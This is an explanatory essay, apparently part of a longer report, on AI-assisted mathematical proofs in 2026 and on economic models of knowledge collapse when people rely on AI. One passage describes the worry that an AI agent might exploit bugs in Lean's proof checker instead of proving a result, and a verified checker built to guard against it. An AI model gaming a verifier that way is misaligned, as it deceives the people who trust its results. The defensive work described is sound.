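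On long tasks, an increase in reliability can also amount to a new ability in practice, even if the base model could already do every step. Suppose a proof has 40 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of completing the proof is about one in a trillion, so no one would ever see it succeed. If training raises its reliability to 98% per step, the chance rises to about 45%.

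Yue and colleagues are right about one important limit. A reward can only reinforce successes that occur, so a model that never solves a problem learns nothing from attempting it. Developers have to start with easier problems or supply part of the solution. But once the model can do the easier steps reliably, it can start to succeed at longer combinations of them, and there is no obvious reason these should be limited to what people have already done.

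### Mathematical proofs in 2026

Mathematics offers the clearest test of how far models can go without new observations, because proving a new theorem requires only the computation to find a proof and a way to check it. A computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean.

In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI followed this with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August 2026. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old idea about when a transformation defined by polynomials can be reversed. Another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old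 Mathematical Idea*.

OpenAI then posed about 4,000 major open problems to an internal model and published results on 372 of them in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Only 21% were counterexamples, so the model was not mainly searching for a single object that breaks a rule. Most results came from one prompt to one AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

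The release also shows why checking matters. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider these corrections normal for research mathematics. The model made no publishable progress on more than 90% of the problems it was given.

On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis describes how closely the number of primes follows a smooth formula, and mathematicians had tried to prove it since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers checked it within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. Dozens of people compiled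 the code, two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent programs checked the proof itself.

Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a shorter version of the proof, with about 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six checkers accepted it. Cutting the proof to less than a two-hundredth of its original length added no information in the classical sense, but it made the argument much easier for people to study.

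People contributed a great deal to this result. Claude was trained on centuries of published mathematics, and the proof derives from an argument that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov devised for a related problem. Alpöge found that two ideas worked together in a simplified setting and steered the search towards a similar situation in the full problem. Claude then supplied central parts of the construction and most of the technical work, some of it in a field where Alpöge had little expertise. Alpöge released the proof before mastering all of it.

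It is uncertain how much such guidance matters. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis and obtained only a partial result, which was an unintended by-product. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), a post on a mathematician's blog, credits Alpöge with unusual success in using AI for new theorems but leaves open how much of it reflects skill and how much reflects better models and more computation. OpenAI's single-prompt results suggest that many proofs need little guidance once someone has chosen the problem.

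In another project, Claude spent eleven days translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Anthropic says that people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the project shows that a model can work out details with little help, but it doesn't show that a model can find new ideas alone.

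The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), argues that the Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss as a problem that happened to suit AI than earlier successes were, because people had named it in advance as a test. He adds that the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test".

Even in mathematics, though, a model's results are only as trustworthy as the verifier. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, including bugs in Lean's own proof checker. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen one do this without being asked, but built a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept false proofs. Volunteers used it on the Riemann proof, but people still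 had to make sure that the formal statement meant what mathematicians intended.

None of this contradicts the data processing inequality. The Riemann hypothesis followed from axioms that people had written down long ago, so an ideal reader would already have known it, though no actual reader did. A model can therefore go beyond what the people it learned from knew, at least where the answer follows from what they wrote and a computer can recognise a correct derivation.

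### Work without a proof checker

Models do less well when the standard of success is harder to write down. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's employees do. Graders scored the results by hand, and no model met the organisation's standard for its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index of standard benchmarks. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for a first attempt and miss the most important findings.

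Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) suggest in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks give a more favorable picture because they often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models for them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, likewise see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

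The gap may not be permanent. In the October round of Epoch AI's tests, the leading models averaged 65%. If the tasks and grading were comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month. Progress on open-ended work may not be slow, even if it is slower than in mathematics.

An automatic score doesn't guarantee success either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Training a model with a proposed method gives a clear measure of how well it works. The agents' best attempts achieved only 15% of the published method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars of computing time. This was one method, so it may have been an unusually hard target. But each check requires an expensive experiment, which leaves far fewer chances to learn from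 failure than a test that a computer can repeat millions of times.

Some of the information a model lacks for Epoch AI's own tasks may never have been written down, such as what employees know about which charts their colleagues find useful and which findings they consider important. The data processing inequality implies that no amount of computation on public text can recover a preference that left no trace in that text. A developer would have to ask the employees or learn from their corrections.

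Using a model as the judge would not fill this gap, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

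## If people ask the model instead of finding out, who supplies new knowledge?

Somebody has to discover a fact before a developer can collect it from an employee or a medical committee. The supply of human knowledge therefore depends on people's choices, and someone who can ask a model has less reason to investigate. The experiments on model collapse left this out by giving each new model a set share of human text. Anthropologists studied a similar problem long before chatbots existed, since people can also copy each other instead of learning for themselves.

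### Rogers' paradox

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, imagined a species that has to match its behaviour to a changing environment. Some members investigate the environment and always find the right behaviour, but investigating lowers their fitness. Others copy a random member of the previous generation, and copying itself lowers their fitness little or not at all.

While copiers are rare, most of them copy someone who has just investigated. They get nearly the same information without the cost, so copying spreads. As it spreads, more copiers copy other copiers, and their information gets older. If a share p of the population copies and the environment changes with probability u in each generation, a copier can expect this fraction of the full benefit of behaving correctly:

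(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

With u = 0.05, that is 95% when almost nobody else copies, about 66% when nine in ten do, and zero when everyone does. Suppose investigating uses up 30% of the benefit, leaving 70%. Copying then spreads until it also yields 70%, which happens when about 88% of the population copies. But investigators get 70% however many others copy, so the population ends up no better off than when everyone investigated, even though copying uses up less of the benefit. This result is known as Rogers' paradox.

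Rogers thought human culture was obviously useful, so he asked what his model had left out. His list included copying the most successful people, improving on what one has copied, and choosing how to learn based on the quality of the available information.

### Skills lost in copying

In Rogers' model, copies are perfect but go out of date. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, studied skills that stay useful but are hard to copy. Everyone tries to imitate the most skilled person. Most fall short, typically by an amount α, but results vary by an amount β, and a few people surpass their teacher. With N learners, the average skill changes in each round by

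−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

A larger group makes more attempts, so its best attempt is likely to be better. About 230 learners can maintain the skill if α is six times β, but it takes about 1,700 if α is eight times β. A shrinking population can therefore lose its difficult skills while keeping its simple ones, even if the environment doesn't change.

Henrich applied this to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared there about 3,500 years ago, while people on the mainland kept making them. Some archaeologists have explained some of the losses as sensible adaptations to a cold coast. Henrich replies that the people of Tierra del Fuego, which is colder, used bone tools, fishing nets and sewn clothing.

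### How much knowledge successive models keep

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, combines the two kinds of loss in one formula for a series of models, each trained partly on fresh human text and partly on its predecessor's output. A new model knows a fact if the fresh text supplies it, which happens with probability φ. Otherwise, the previous model must have known the fact, the copy must have preserved it (probability σ), and it must still be true (probability 1 − u). If q is the share of facts that the current model has right, the next model's share is

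q_next = φ + (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u) × q

and over many generations it settles at

q* = φ / (1 − (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u))

Suppose fresh text supplies 30% of the facts and copying preserves 90%. The share of facts the models get right settles at 81% if the world never changes and at 69% if a tenth of the facts change in each generation. Imperfect copying leaves some facts out of a model, and changes in the world make some of its answers outdated.

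Le first tested the unchanging case by counting rare words, those outside the 1,000 most common. Le trained simple models, which predict each word from the previous two, on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick* for 12 generations. Le also trained OPT-125m, the small language model from Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, on Wikipedia articles for 10 generations. The table gives the share of the original rare words that remained in the training text.

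| Fresh human text in each generation | Word model, Darwin | Word model, Melville | OPT-125m, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 18% | 59% |
| 10% | 49% | 47% | 69% |
| 30% | 75% | 73% | 81% |
| 50% | 86% | 87% | 89% |

Chance alone explains the word models' losses. Le drew words at random from the previous generation's word counts, without using a language model, and predicted all of the word models' results to within three percentage points. With no fresh text, the same method predicted that OPT-125m would keep only 33%. OPT-125m kept more, probably because each generation started again from Meta's original parameters, which held words from a lot of other text.

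To test facts that change, Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities. Between generations, each person moved with a set probability, and the fresh text gave where people currently lived. Each generation started from OPT-125m's original parameters in one design and from the previous generation's parameters in the other. The table shows correct answers with 30% fresh text, with outdated answers in brackets.

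| Chance that a fact changes per generation | Restarted | Inherited | Trained only on current human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% (0%) | 65% (0%) | 55% |
| 5% | 20% (2%) | 55% (5%) | 53% |
| 10% | 18% (3%) | 50% (8%) | 53% |
| 20% | 15% (5%) | 40% (14%) | 52% |
| 40% | 12% (8%) | 28% (21%) | 53% |

Models that inherited their parameters accumulated facts over the generations. When nothing changed, they even beat models trained only on current human text. When facts changed quickly, they gave outdated answers for about one person in five because they retained old facts. Le measured φ and σ for restarted models in the unchanging world and used them to predict those models' results in the changing worlds. The predictions were off by less than three percentage points on average, excluding the 200 most frequently mentioned people. They failed for those 200 and fit the models with inherited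 parameters poorly.

New research papers add vocabulary but rarely contradict individual sentences in older ones. Le also trained OPT-125m on research abstracts from 2023 to 2026, and replacing all the source text in every generation made little difference. In this experiment, models that inherited parameters became worse at predicting rare words than restarted models.

### Filters that favour common text

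Filtering synthetic text can speed up the loss. Le had OPT-125m generate twice as much text as it needed and kept the half it rated most probable. After ten generations without fresh text, 5% of the rare words remained, compared with 57% after keeping a random half. The model's writing also became repetitive, with 267 distinct three-word sequences per 1,000 words instead of 940.

This filter did not harm the word models, but they lost nearly all their rare words when Le selected sentences for their resemblance to human text. This happened because rare content resembles other text least. Favouring rare words instead preserved about half of them, but it made predictions much worse because it also preserved rare mistakes.

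Anthropologists would call most of these filters conformist because they select what is already common. Le did not test verifiers, which judge an answer by something other than how closely it resembles existing text.

### When the writers can ask the model

Le then lets people decide how much fresh text there is. A correct answer is worth 1, and finding it out costs c. A share h of people find out for themselves and are always right. The rest ask the model for free and are right with probability a, the model's accuracy. Everyone writes down what they believe, models write a further share s of all text directly, and the next model trains on the mixture. Only the people who found out add fresh data, so the fresh share is f = (1 − s) × h, and the next model's accuracy is

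a_next = (1 − u) × (f + (1 − f) × σ × a)

People switch to whichever option pays more. Finding out earns 1 − c and asking earns a, so people stop switching when

a = 1 − c

With perfect copying (σ = 1), keeping the model at this accuracy takes a fresh share of

f = u(1 − c) / (c(1 − u))

Suppose 5% of facts change with each new model, a right answer is worth 1, and the effort of finding it out reduces that value by 0.3. The model ends up right 70% of the time, which requires about 12% of its training text to be fresh. If models write 30% of the text and people write the rest, 17.5% of people must keep finding things out (0.123/0.7). Everyone's average payoff is 0.7, the same as before the model existed.

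The gains disappear gradually. When the model is new, most people still investigate, so its answers are accurate and everyone benefits. In Le's simulation, average payoffs rise at first and then fall back to 0.7 as people come to rely on the model. An evaluation soon after release would therefore overstate the long-run benefits.

Better copying would not make the model more accurate in the long run. If copying preserved only 90% of facts, the fresh share would have to be about 29%. Perfect copying would lower it to 12%, but accuracy would stay at 70% because people would investigate less in response. The model would be least reliable on the questions that people find hardest to answer without it. It would be right 90% of the time about things that take 0.1 units of effort to find out, but only half the time about things that take 0.5.

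More people also have to investigate when models write more of the text. If models wrote 60% of the text instead of 30%, about 31% of people would have to investigate. If models wrote more than 88%, the model would not be worth asking, even if everybody else investigated. Unless copying is perfect, some people must keep investigating even if the world never changes. If copying were 90% accurate, the fresh share would have to be about 19%.

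### Why cheap checking helps

Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical Social Learning*, proposed a way out of Rogers' paradox, in which people copy first and investigate only if the copy turns out to be wrong. In Le's version, a user asks the model, pays c_v to check the answer, and pays c to find out only if the check fails. This earns

1 − c_v − (1 − a) × c

If the model is right 70% of the time and checking costs 0.05, a checker earns 0.86, compared with 0.70 for everyone else. Checking therefore spreads out of self-interest. Checkers write down correct facts, so later models improve. As errors become rarer, checking pays less, and some people go back to simply asking. The population settles where both pay the same:

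a = 1 − c_v / (1 − c) = 1 − 0.05/0.7 ≈ 0.93

The model is then right 93% of the time, and everyone earns 0.93 on average. This outcome is stable because if too few people check, the model's accuracy falls and checking becomes more rewarding.

Checking has to be cheap enough, however:

c_v < c × (1 − c)

At the old equilibrium, the model is right with probability 1 − c, and in those cases a check saves the user the cost c of finding out. The check must cost less than the expected saving, c(1 − c), which is 0.21 in the example. For a question that costs 0.9 to investigate, the limit is 0.09, a tenth of that cost. The hardest questions therefore need checks that cost far less than an investigation.

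Keeping the model at 93% also takes a great deal of checking. In the example, 68% of the training text has to come from people who know the right answer, so if models write 30% of all text, about 98% of people have to check. If models write more than about a third, the model cannot stay at 93% even if everyone checks. Some benefit would remain, though. If models wrote 60% of the text and everyone checked, people would still earn about 0.92.

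These figures are based on the assumption that a check always reveals whether an answer is right. Running a program can show with little effort whether it works. But someone who checks a drug dose on three websites that copied it from a chatbot has spent effort without learning whether the dose is right. A link to the clinical trial is better, because a reader can quickly confirm what was reported, though not whether the trial was sound.

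Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, also found that it matters when people use their own judgment. They simulated 1,000 people and an AI that always knew as much as the average person. Adding the AI left the long-run level of knowledge unchanged, even when learning from it was easier or more reliable than copying another person. Withholding the AI whenever people could expect to do better alone greatly reduced reliance on it but did not raise the level of knowledge either. This moved people between two options that already benefited them about equally.

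Letting people reject a wrong answer and then investigate did raise the level, though by less in a fast-changing world. In this simulation people could recognise wrong answers without effort, whereas Le's condition limits how much effort that may take.

Collins and colleagues also assumed that relying on the AI damages people's skills. Each time a person learned from the AI, their chance of succeeding alone fell by a tenth, so after ten uses it was about 35% of its original value. This loss of skill cancelled some of the benefit of rejecting wrong answers. When people could also copy each other, knowledge stayed high because they relied less on the AI.

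### How far the assumptions hold

The claim that nobody gains depends on everyone facing the same cost of finding out. Le also considers costs that vary from person to person, spread evenly between 0 and 0.6. This is closer to real life, where a cardiologist can look up a trial in minutes and most patients could not interpret it. People who can investigate easily continue to do so, and the rest ask the model. The model is then right 81% of the time, and the average payoff is 0.84, compared with 0.70 without the model. The gains go to people who would find it hard to investigate. Machine-written text still reduces accuracy in this version, from 84% when there is none to 76% when its share reaches 60%.

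Le's basic model repeats a statement as often as it appears in the training text, so copies of an old finding make the model less likely to repeat a new one. A model that always gave the majority answer would do worse, because it would repeat the old fact until fresh reports outnumbered the copies. For its accuracy to settle at 70%, the fresh share would have to be 32% instead of 12%.

A model that recognised a good source could do much better than either. If it gives more weight to one health authority's revised dose than to a thousand older pages, that revision can correct the answers given to millions of people. The 17.5% figure applies when developers give a careful report and a repeated rumour equal weight, so it is not a forecast of how many people must do research.

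The theory also treats facts as independent. But someone who works out how a drug damages the liver may correct answers about several related drugs, which would reduce the number of investigations needed. A mistaken explanation could spread errors in the same way. The theory also doesn't account for investigators sometimes being wrong.

None of Le's language models had more than 125 million parameters, and no real users took part. Programmers have behaved as the theory predicts in one respect. They first took routine questions to ChatGPT and kept asking each other about unfamiliar ones. But the predicted fall in accuracy has not appeared, and new models have generally been better than old ones. We could still be in the early phase that Le simulated, before people rely on models enough to reduce the supply of new knowledge. Model developers may also have other sources of knowledge, such as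 paid experts and automatic tests.

Le's most important assumption for the future is that models never find anything out for themselves. Suppose models established 30% of the statements in their training text through their own tests and experiments. With perfect copying and u = 0.05, Le's formula gives about 85% accuracy, even if no human investigates. People whose cost of investigating is 0.3 would have no reason to investigate, and their payoff would be 0.85 instead of 0.7.

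Collins and colleagues simulated an AI that learns for itself. When this learning took little effort, the population's knowledge rose substantially if the AI was usually right, but if the AI was often wrong, knowledge fell unless people could reject its answers.

Using many AI agents does not remove the problem, because agents can copy each other too. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), language-model agents chose among options with unknown rewards. Agents that could observe others did not reliably do better than agents working alone, even after the researchers corrected for too little exploration and for turns when agents failed to act.

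### Models in which AI makes people worse off

In Rogers' model, copying brings no lasting gain or harm. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion by changing who bears the consequences of bad work. In its model, two people share the value of a joint product, and each can work by hand, use AI or do nothing. The AI's work gets worse as more people use it.

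One study proves that AI always lowers the average payoff if people would have done the task anyway and the AI deteriorates fast enough that some of them still work by hand. In one numerical example, half the population ends up using AI, and the average payoff falls from 2.5 to 2.25. An AI user saves effort, but a partner bears half the loss from the poorer result. For tasks that nobody would otherwise do, AI raises the average payoff.

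The theorem assumes that AI work is never better than human work and that AI work gets worse as more people use AI. Neither assumption fits mathematics, where models have proved results that people had not, and a proof checker can keep false proofs out of the training data. The assumptions are more plausible for work such as journalism, where much of the value comes from reporting something new.

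*Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (2024) models users who choose between a chatbot and a human forum that becomes less useful as people leave it. In one example, the chatbot is never retrained, so its answers get worse over time. Users gain at first, but after the sixth round their total benefit is lower than if the chatbot had never existed.

### Evidence from Wikipedia

Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, tried to measure such a feedback in real data. Their equation for the growth of an archive is

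growth = α_H × human contributors + α_A × AI use × share of AI text admitted − loss of old material

Researchers fitted a mathematical model to new pages on English Wikipedia in the 33 months before ChatGPT's release and the 33 months after. The human coefficient, α_H, fell from 0.70 to 0.22, and the AI coefficient, α_A, rose from almost zero to 0.96. They interpret this as AI partly replacing human contributions.

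The data cannot support that conclusion because the researchers did not identify any AI-written pages. They used Wikipedia's page views as a stand-in for AI use, so the fit shows that page views became a better predictor of new pages after 2022, relative to the number of active editors. A change in Wikipedia's rules or editors' habits could have the same effect. Page views may even fall as AI use rises, since readers who switch to a chatbot view fewer pages. Nettasinghe and Zhao call the fit a proof of concept, not a causal test.

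Their simulations suggest that admitting only accurate AI text can protect an archive. In the worst case, AI writes most of the archive, people learn mainly from AI, and both human skill and the archive's quality decline. Both recover under a stricter admission rule, but that run also had five times the human contribution rate and a lower AI rate, so it does not show how much of the recovery was due to the rule. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, also find both improvement and decline, depending on how heavily people rely on AI. They present their equations as a conceptual framework and have not tested them against data.

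### Paying people to find things out

In Le's theory, too few people investigate because someone who discovers a fact gets no reward when the next model passes it on. A subsidy could correct this. If everyone who investigates receives 0.1, their cost falls from 0.3 to 0.2, and the model's accuracy settles at 80%. About 30% of people then investigate if models write 30% of the text. The subsidy costs about 0.03 per person, so everyone is left with about 0.77 instead of 0.70.

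Paying for an existing article helps the next AI model only if the payment leads someone to investigate something new. *Market Design for AI* (2026) argues that collecting online content for free weakens people's incentive to create it, and proposes that intermediaries run a market for this data. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) argues that payment can backfire. In its model, the AI gets worse when creators withhold their work, so a payment that persuades them to contribute also improves the AI that competes with them.

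Much new knowledge comes from people whose job is to find things out, such as medical researchers, public statisticians and reporters. A statistician who measures unemployment cannot replace the survey with a chatbot's answer. The supply of this kind of knowledge depends less on what individuals gain from asking a model than on whether governments, companies and readers keep paying for the work.

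## Can more accurate AI advice leave a society knowing less?

In Le's version of Rogers' paradox, people end up no better off than before they could ask a model. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a theory in which people could end up worse off, even if the AI's advice is excellent, because they have less reason to learn.

### General knowledge as a by-product

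The theory makes four assumptions, which a doctor's work can illustrate:

1. Good decisions need both general knowledge, such as how a disease develops, and knowledge of the case at hand, such as this patient's symptoms.
2. Effort produces both. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and also a little about the disease.
3. The doctor's small addition to general knowledge mostly benefits other doctors and their patients, so it gives the doctor no reason to make the effort.
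4. AI advice about the patient replaces the doctor's effort but adds nothing to general knowledge.

Acemoglu and colleagues treat both kinds of knowledge as estimates and measure them by their precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. Let P(x) be the chance that an estimate with precision x falls within a fixed margin of the truth. In the simplest version, a decision succeeds only if both estimates do, so a person who makes effort e expects a payoff of

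P(K) × P(C) − cost of e

K is the precision of the community's general knowledge, and C is the precision of what the person knows about their own case:

C = prior knowledge + what e adds + A

where A is the precision of the AI's advice. General knowledge changes from one period to the next according to

1/K_next = 1/(K + what everyone's effort adds) + v

Here v measures how fast the world changes, for instance through new diseases and treatments. If everyone stopped learning, K would sink towards zero.

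People increase their effort until the benefit of a little more would only make up for the extra work. The payoff is the product of the two chances, so effort is worth more when general knowledge is good. Better AI advice makes effort worth less, because an already accurate estimate is hard to improve.

### Why the gains can reverse

The table shows the long-run results for one set of illustrative values. Effort e reduces a person's payoff by e²/2, C is 1 + e + A, everyone's combined effort adds 10e to general knowledge, v is 0.25, and the margin is 1.

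| Chance that the AI's advice is right | Effort, compared with no AI | Right about the general part | Right about their own case | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 83% | 72% | 0.58 |
| 68% | 44% | 76% | 85% | 0.65 |
| 84% | 20% | 69% | 92% | 0.63 |
| 95% | 5% | 53% | 97% | 0.51 |
| 99.5% | 0.2% | 28% | 99.7% | 0.28 |

The payoff is highest when the AI is right a little over 70% of the time. Below that accuracy, people gain more from better advice than they lose from weaker general knowledge. Above it, the advice has little room to improve, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm.

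The harm takes time to appear. If 95% accurate advice arrived while general knowledge was still at its old level, the payoff would first rise from 0.58 to 0.81. It would then fall to 0.51 as general knowledge became outdated and too few people renewed it.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on how much people know about their own case beforehand, the long-run payoff has a single peak as AI accuracy rises. For some parameter values, the peak is at zero accuracy, so any AI advice does harm in the long run.

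This result depends heavily on the assumption that knowing one's own case is worthless without general knowledge. A patient can take the right tablet without understanding how it works, but somebody must have that general knowledge and keep it current. The theory is therefore more plausible for doctors, engineers and others whose daily work adds to their profession's knowledge than for people who only used that knowledge.

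### When collapse becomes a trap

In the table, general knowledge declines gradually and would recover if people stopped using the AI. Whether a community can get stuck without general knowledge depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1%. The critical value is 4, at which a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about 34%.

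The number comes from the case where little general knowledge (K) is left. If K halves, people need only a quarter as much effort to keep it from falling further. The reward for effort falls by about 29%, because in this case it is proportional to the square root of K. With an elasticity of 4, effort also falls to a quarter, which is just enough. With an elasticity of 6, it falls to an eighth, which is too little to stop the decline.

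When the elasticity is above 4, a community can have two stable steady states, or levels of knowledge it returns to after a small disturbance. In one, people know a lot and keep learning. In the other, general knowledge has vanished and nobody has a reason to rebuild it, because knowledge of one's own case is useless without it. A tipping point lies between them. As AI advice becomes more accurate, the high steady state falls and the tipping point rises until they meet. If advice becomes more accurate than that, general knowledge eventually vanishes, however much the community knew at the start.

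Social media discussion of this paper has often left out these conditions. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, found posts claiming that AI is mathematically guaranteed to destroy human knowledge. The theory predicts a trap only if effort is very elastic, and nobody has measured whether it is. Below an elasticity of 4, better advice still erodes general knowledge, but the community can recover from any level above zero.

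### AI that adds general knowledge

In the basic version, AI contributes nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in two ways. In one, a better AI also helps people pool what they learn, as if more people belonged to the same community. If pooling improves too slowly, general knowledge still approaches zero as the advice becomes perfect. To prevent this with the effort cost used in the table, the effective size of the community would have to grow by at least 65% for every unit of precision the AI gains.

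In the other, synthetic data adds a fixed amount of precision to general knowledge in each period. Acemoglu and colleagues are thinking of subjects such as games and formal proofs, where a program can check the results. General knowledge then never falls to zero, because synthetic data adds some even if nobody makes an effort. It still declines as AI advice improves, and they conclude that their main results hold as long as synthetic data can't fully replace human knowledge.

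This proof is about the amount of knowledge, though, not how well off people are. Suppose synthetic data added 0.5 units of precision per period in the earlier example, where people add about 1.7 without AI. As advice improved from none to 99.5% accurate, the chance of being right about the general part would still fall from 85% to 73%, but the payoff would rise from 0.60 to 0.72, with almost no decline after its peak. A modest supply of knowledge from AI could therefore remove most of the harm without stopping the loss of human knowledge.

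### Limiting accuracy on purpose

If very accurate advice does harm, a regulator could require developers to add random errors to it. For communities whose general knowledge is at risk of collapse, Acemoglu and colleagues derive a two-phase policy. The regulator first blocks all AI advice, so that people learn for themselves and general knowledge recovers. It then allows advice again but permanently caps its accuracy at the level that gives the highest long-run payoff.

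With a cap on AI accuracy, a patient could get a worse recommendation than the AI could have given, for the sake of knowledge that would mainly help others later. In the theory, a policy's value is its average payoff over an unlimited future, so the losses of people who live through the ban don't affect that value. The ban also works only if general knowledge is still above the tipping point that would exist without AI.

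A regulator capping precision would also have little room for error. In very large communities with an elasticity of 5, the best level of precision is about 83% of the level that triggers collapse, so setting the cap 20% too high could cause a collapse.

Kallel and El Louadi add that no developer wants to make its own product worse, and that countries would have to agree on limits and check that others complied. They consider rules for individual professions more realistic, since several professions already restrict how their members give advice.

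Better sharing of human knowledge is a much more attractive remedy. In the theory, it always makes people better off, because each person's effort helps more people and good general knowledge makes further effort more worthwhile. But in large communities, the maximum accuracy AI advice can reach before general knowledge collapses grows only with the logarithm of the community's size, so doubling that maximum would require squaring the number of people who share what they learn.

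### AI that learns from beliefs it has shaped

People also ask AI about general questions, and it partly learns the answers from people it has already influenced. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study this loop. Each person starts with an independent estimate of some unknown quantity, then repeatedly adjusts it towards the beliefs of the people they listen to. The best possible result is the average of all the original estimates. With an AI, the beliefs change as follows:

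AI's next answer = ρ × its last answer + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's beliefs

person's next belief = (1 − β) × average belief of the people they listen to + β × AI's last answer

β is how much a person relies on the AI, and a low ρ means that the AI updates quickly. The weights in the AI's average reflect how much of its training data comes from each group.

Social networks distort beliefs even without AI. Suppose a majority group is twice as large as a minority, and people are five times as likely to be in contact with a given member of their own group as with a given member of the other. The majority makes up 67% of the population, but its original estimates get about 76% of the weight in the final consensus. An AI could correct this by giving the minority's beliefs more weight, but too much would overrepresent the minority. The right amount depends on how separate the groups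 are and how much each relies on the AI.

Developers rarely know either of these things, so Acemoglu and colleagues looked for training weights that would improve the consensus across a wide range of conditions. They found a range of such weights if the AI updates slowly enough, but practically none if it updates faster than a certain threshold, because it then picks up the distortions in current beliefs and feeds them straight back. The proof assumes that the conditions include very strong segregation. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, they must include societies where contact within a group is at least 40 times as likely as contact between groups. An AI that updates quickly may still help in a particular society.

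More importantly, nobody in this theory learns anything new after the start, so fast updating has harms but no benefits. In reality, an AI that updates slowly would keep recommending an old drug dose after researchers had found it harmful. The theory gives a reason not to retrain quickly on opinions the AI has shaped, but no reason to delay adding new measurements.

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global AI with several specialised ones. Suppose people in a farming region know about soil and people in a port know about shipping. If one AI learns about soil only from the farming region and another learns about shipping only from the port, beliefs on both subjects are more accurate than with no AI. A global AI does worse than the specialised ones on at least one subject, because it can't change the weight it gives each group from one subject to another. Giving the farmers more weight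 improves the AI's answers about soil but worsens those about shipping.

This argument is weaker against a global model that can give people more weight on the subjects they know. Such a model could match the specialised models by giving farmers more weight on soil and dock workers more weight on shipping. The theory assumes that the global model can't do this. Real language models can treat sources differently by subject, but it is unclear how well they do so when the informed group is small and has written little.

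### A narrower range of knowledge

A society can also lose knowledge by concentrating on what is already widely known. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates 25 people who repeatedly choose whether to do their own research, ask an AI or learn nothing. It represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. Research can turn up any idea on the curve, while the AI offers only ideas within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre. The simulation calculates public belief from the 100 most recent findings, whatever their source.

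People can correct the balance themselves, because finding a rare idea becomes more valuable once the public neglects such ideas, and people gradually notice this from past results. If the AI costs as much as research, public belief stays close to the truth, at a distance of 0.09 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The distance is 0.22 if the AI is 20% cheaper, which Peterson reports as 2.3 times further from the truth, and 0.40 if it is 50% cheaper.

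These figures depend on how much the AI leaves out. With a cut-off at 0.75 standard deviations, the AI leaves out more than two-fifths of what there is to know. With a cut-off at two standard deviations, it has hardly any effect on public belief. The loss grows over time only if each new generation assumes that current public belief is everything worth knowing. The loss is also much smaller if people quickly notice that rare ideas have become valuable.

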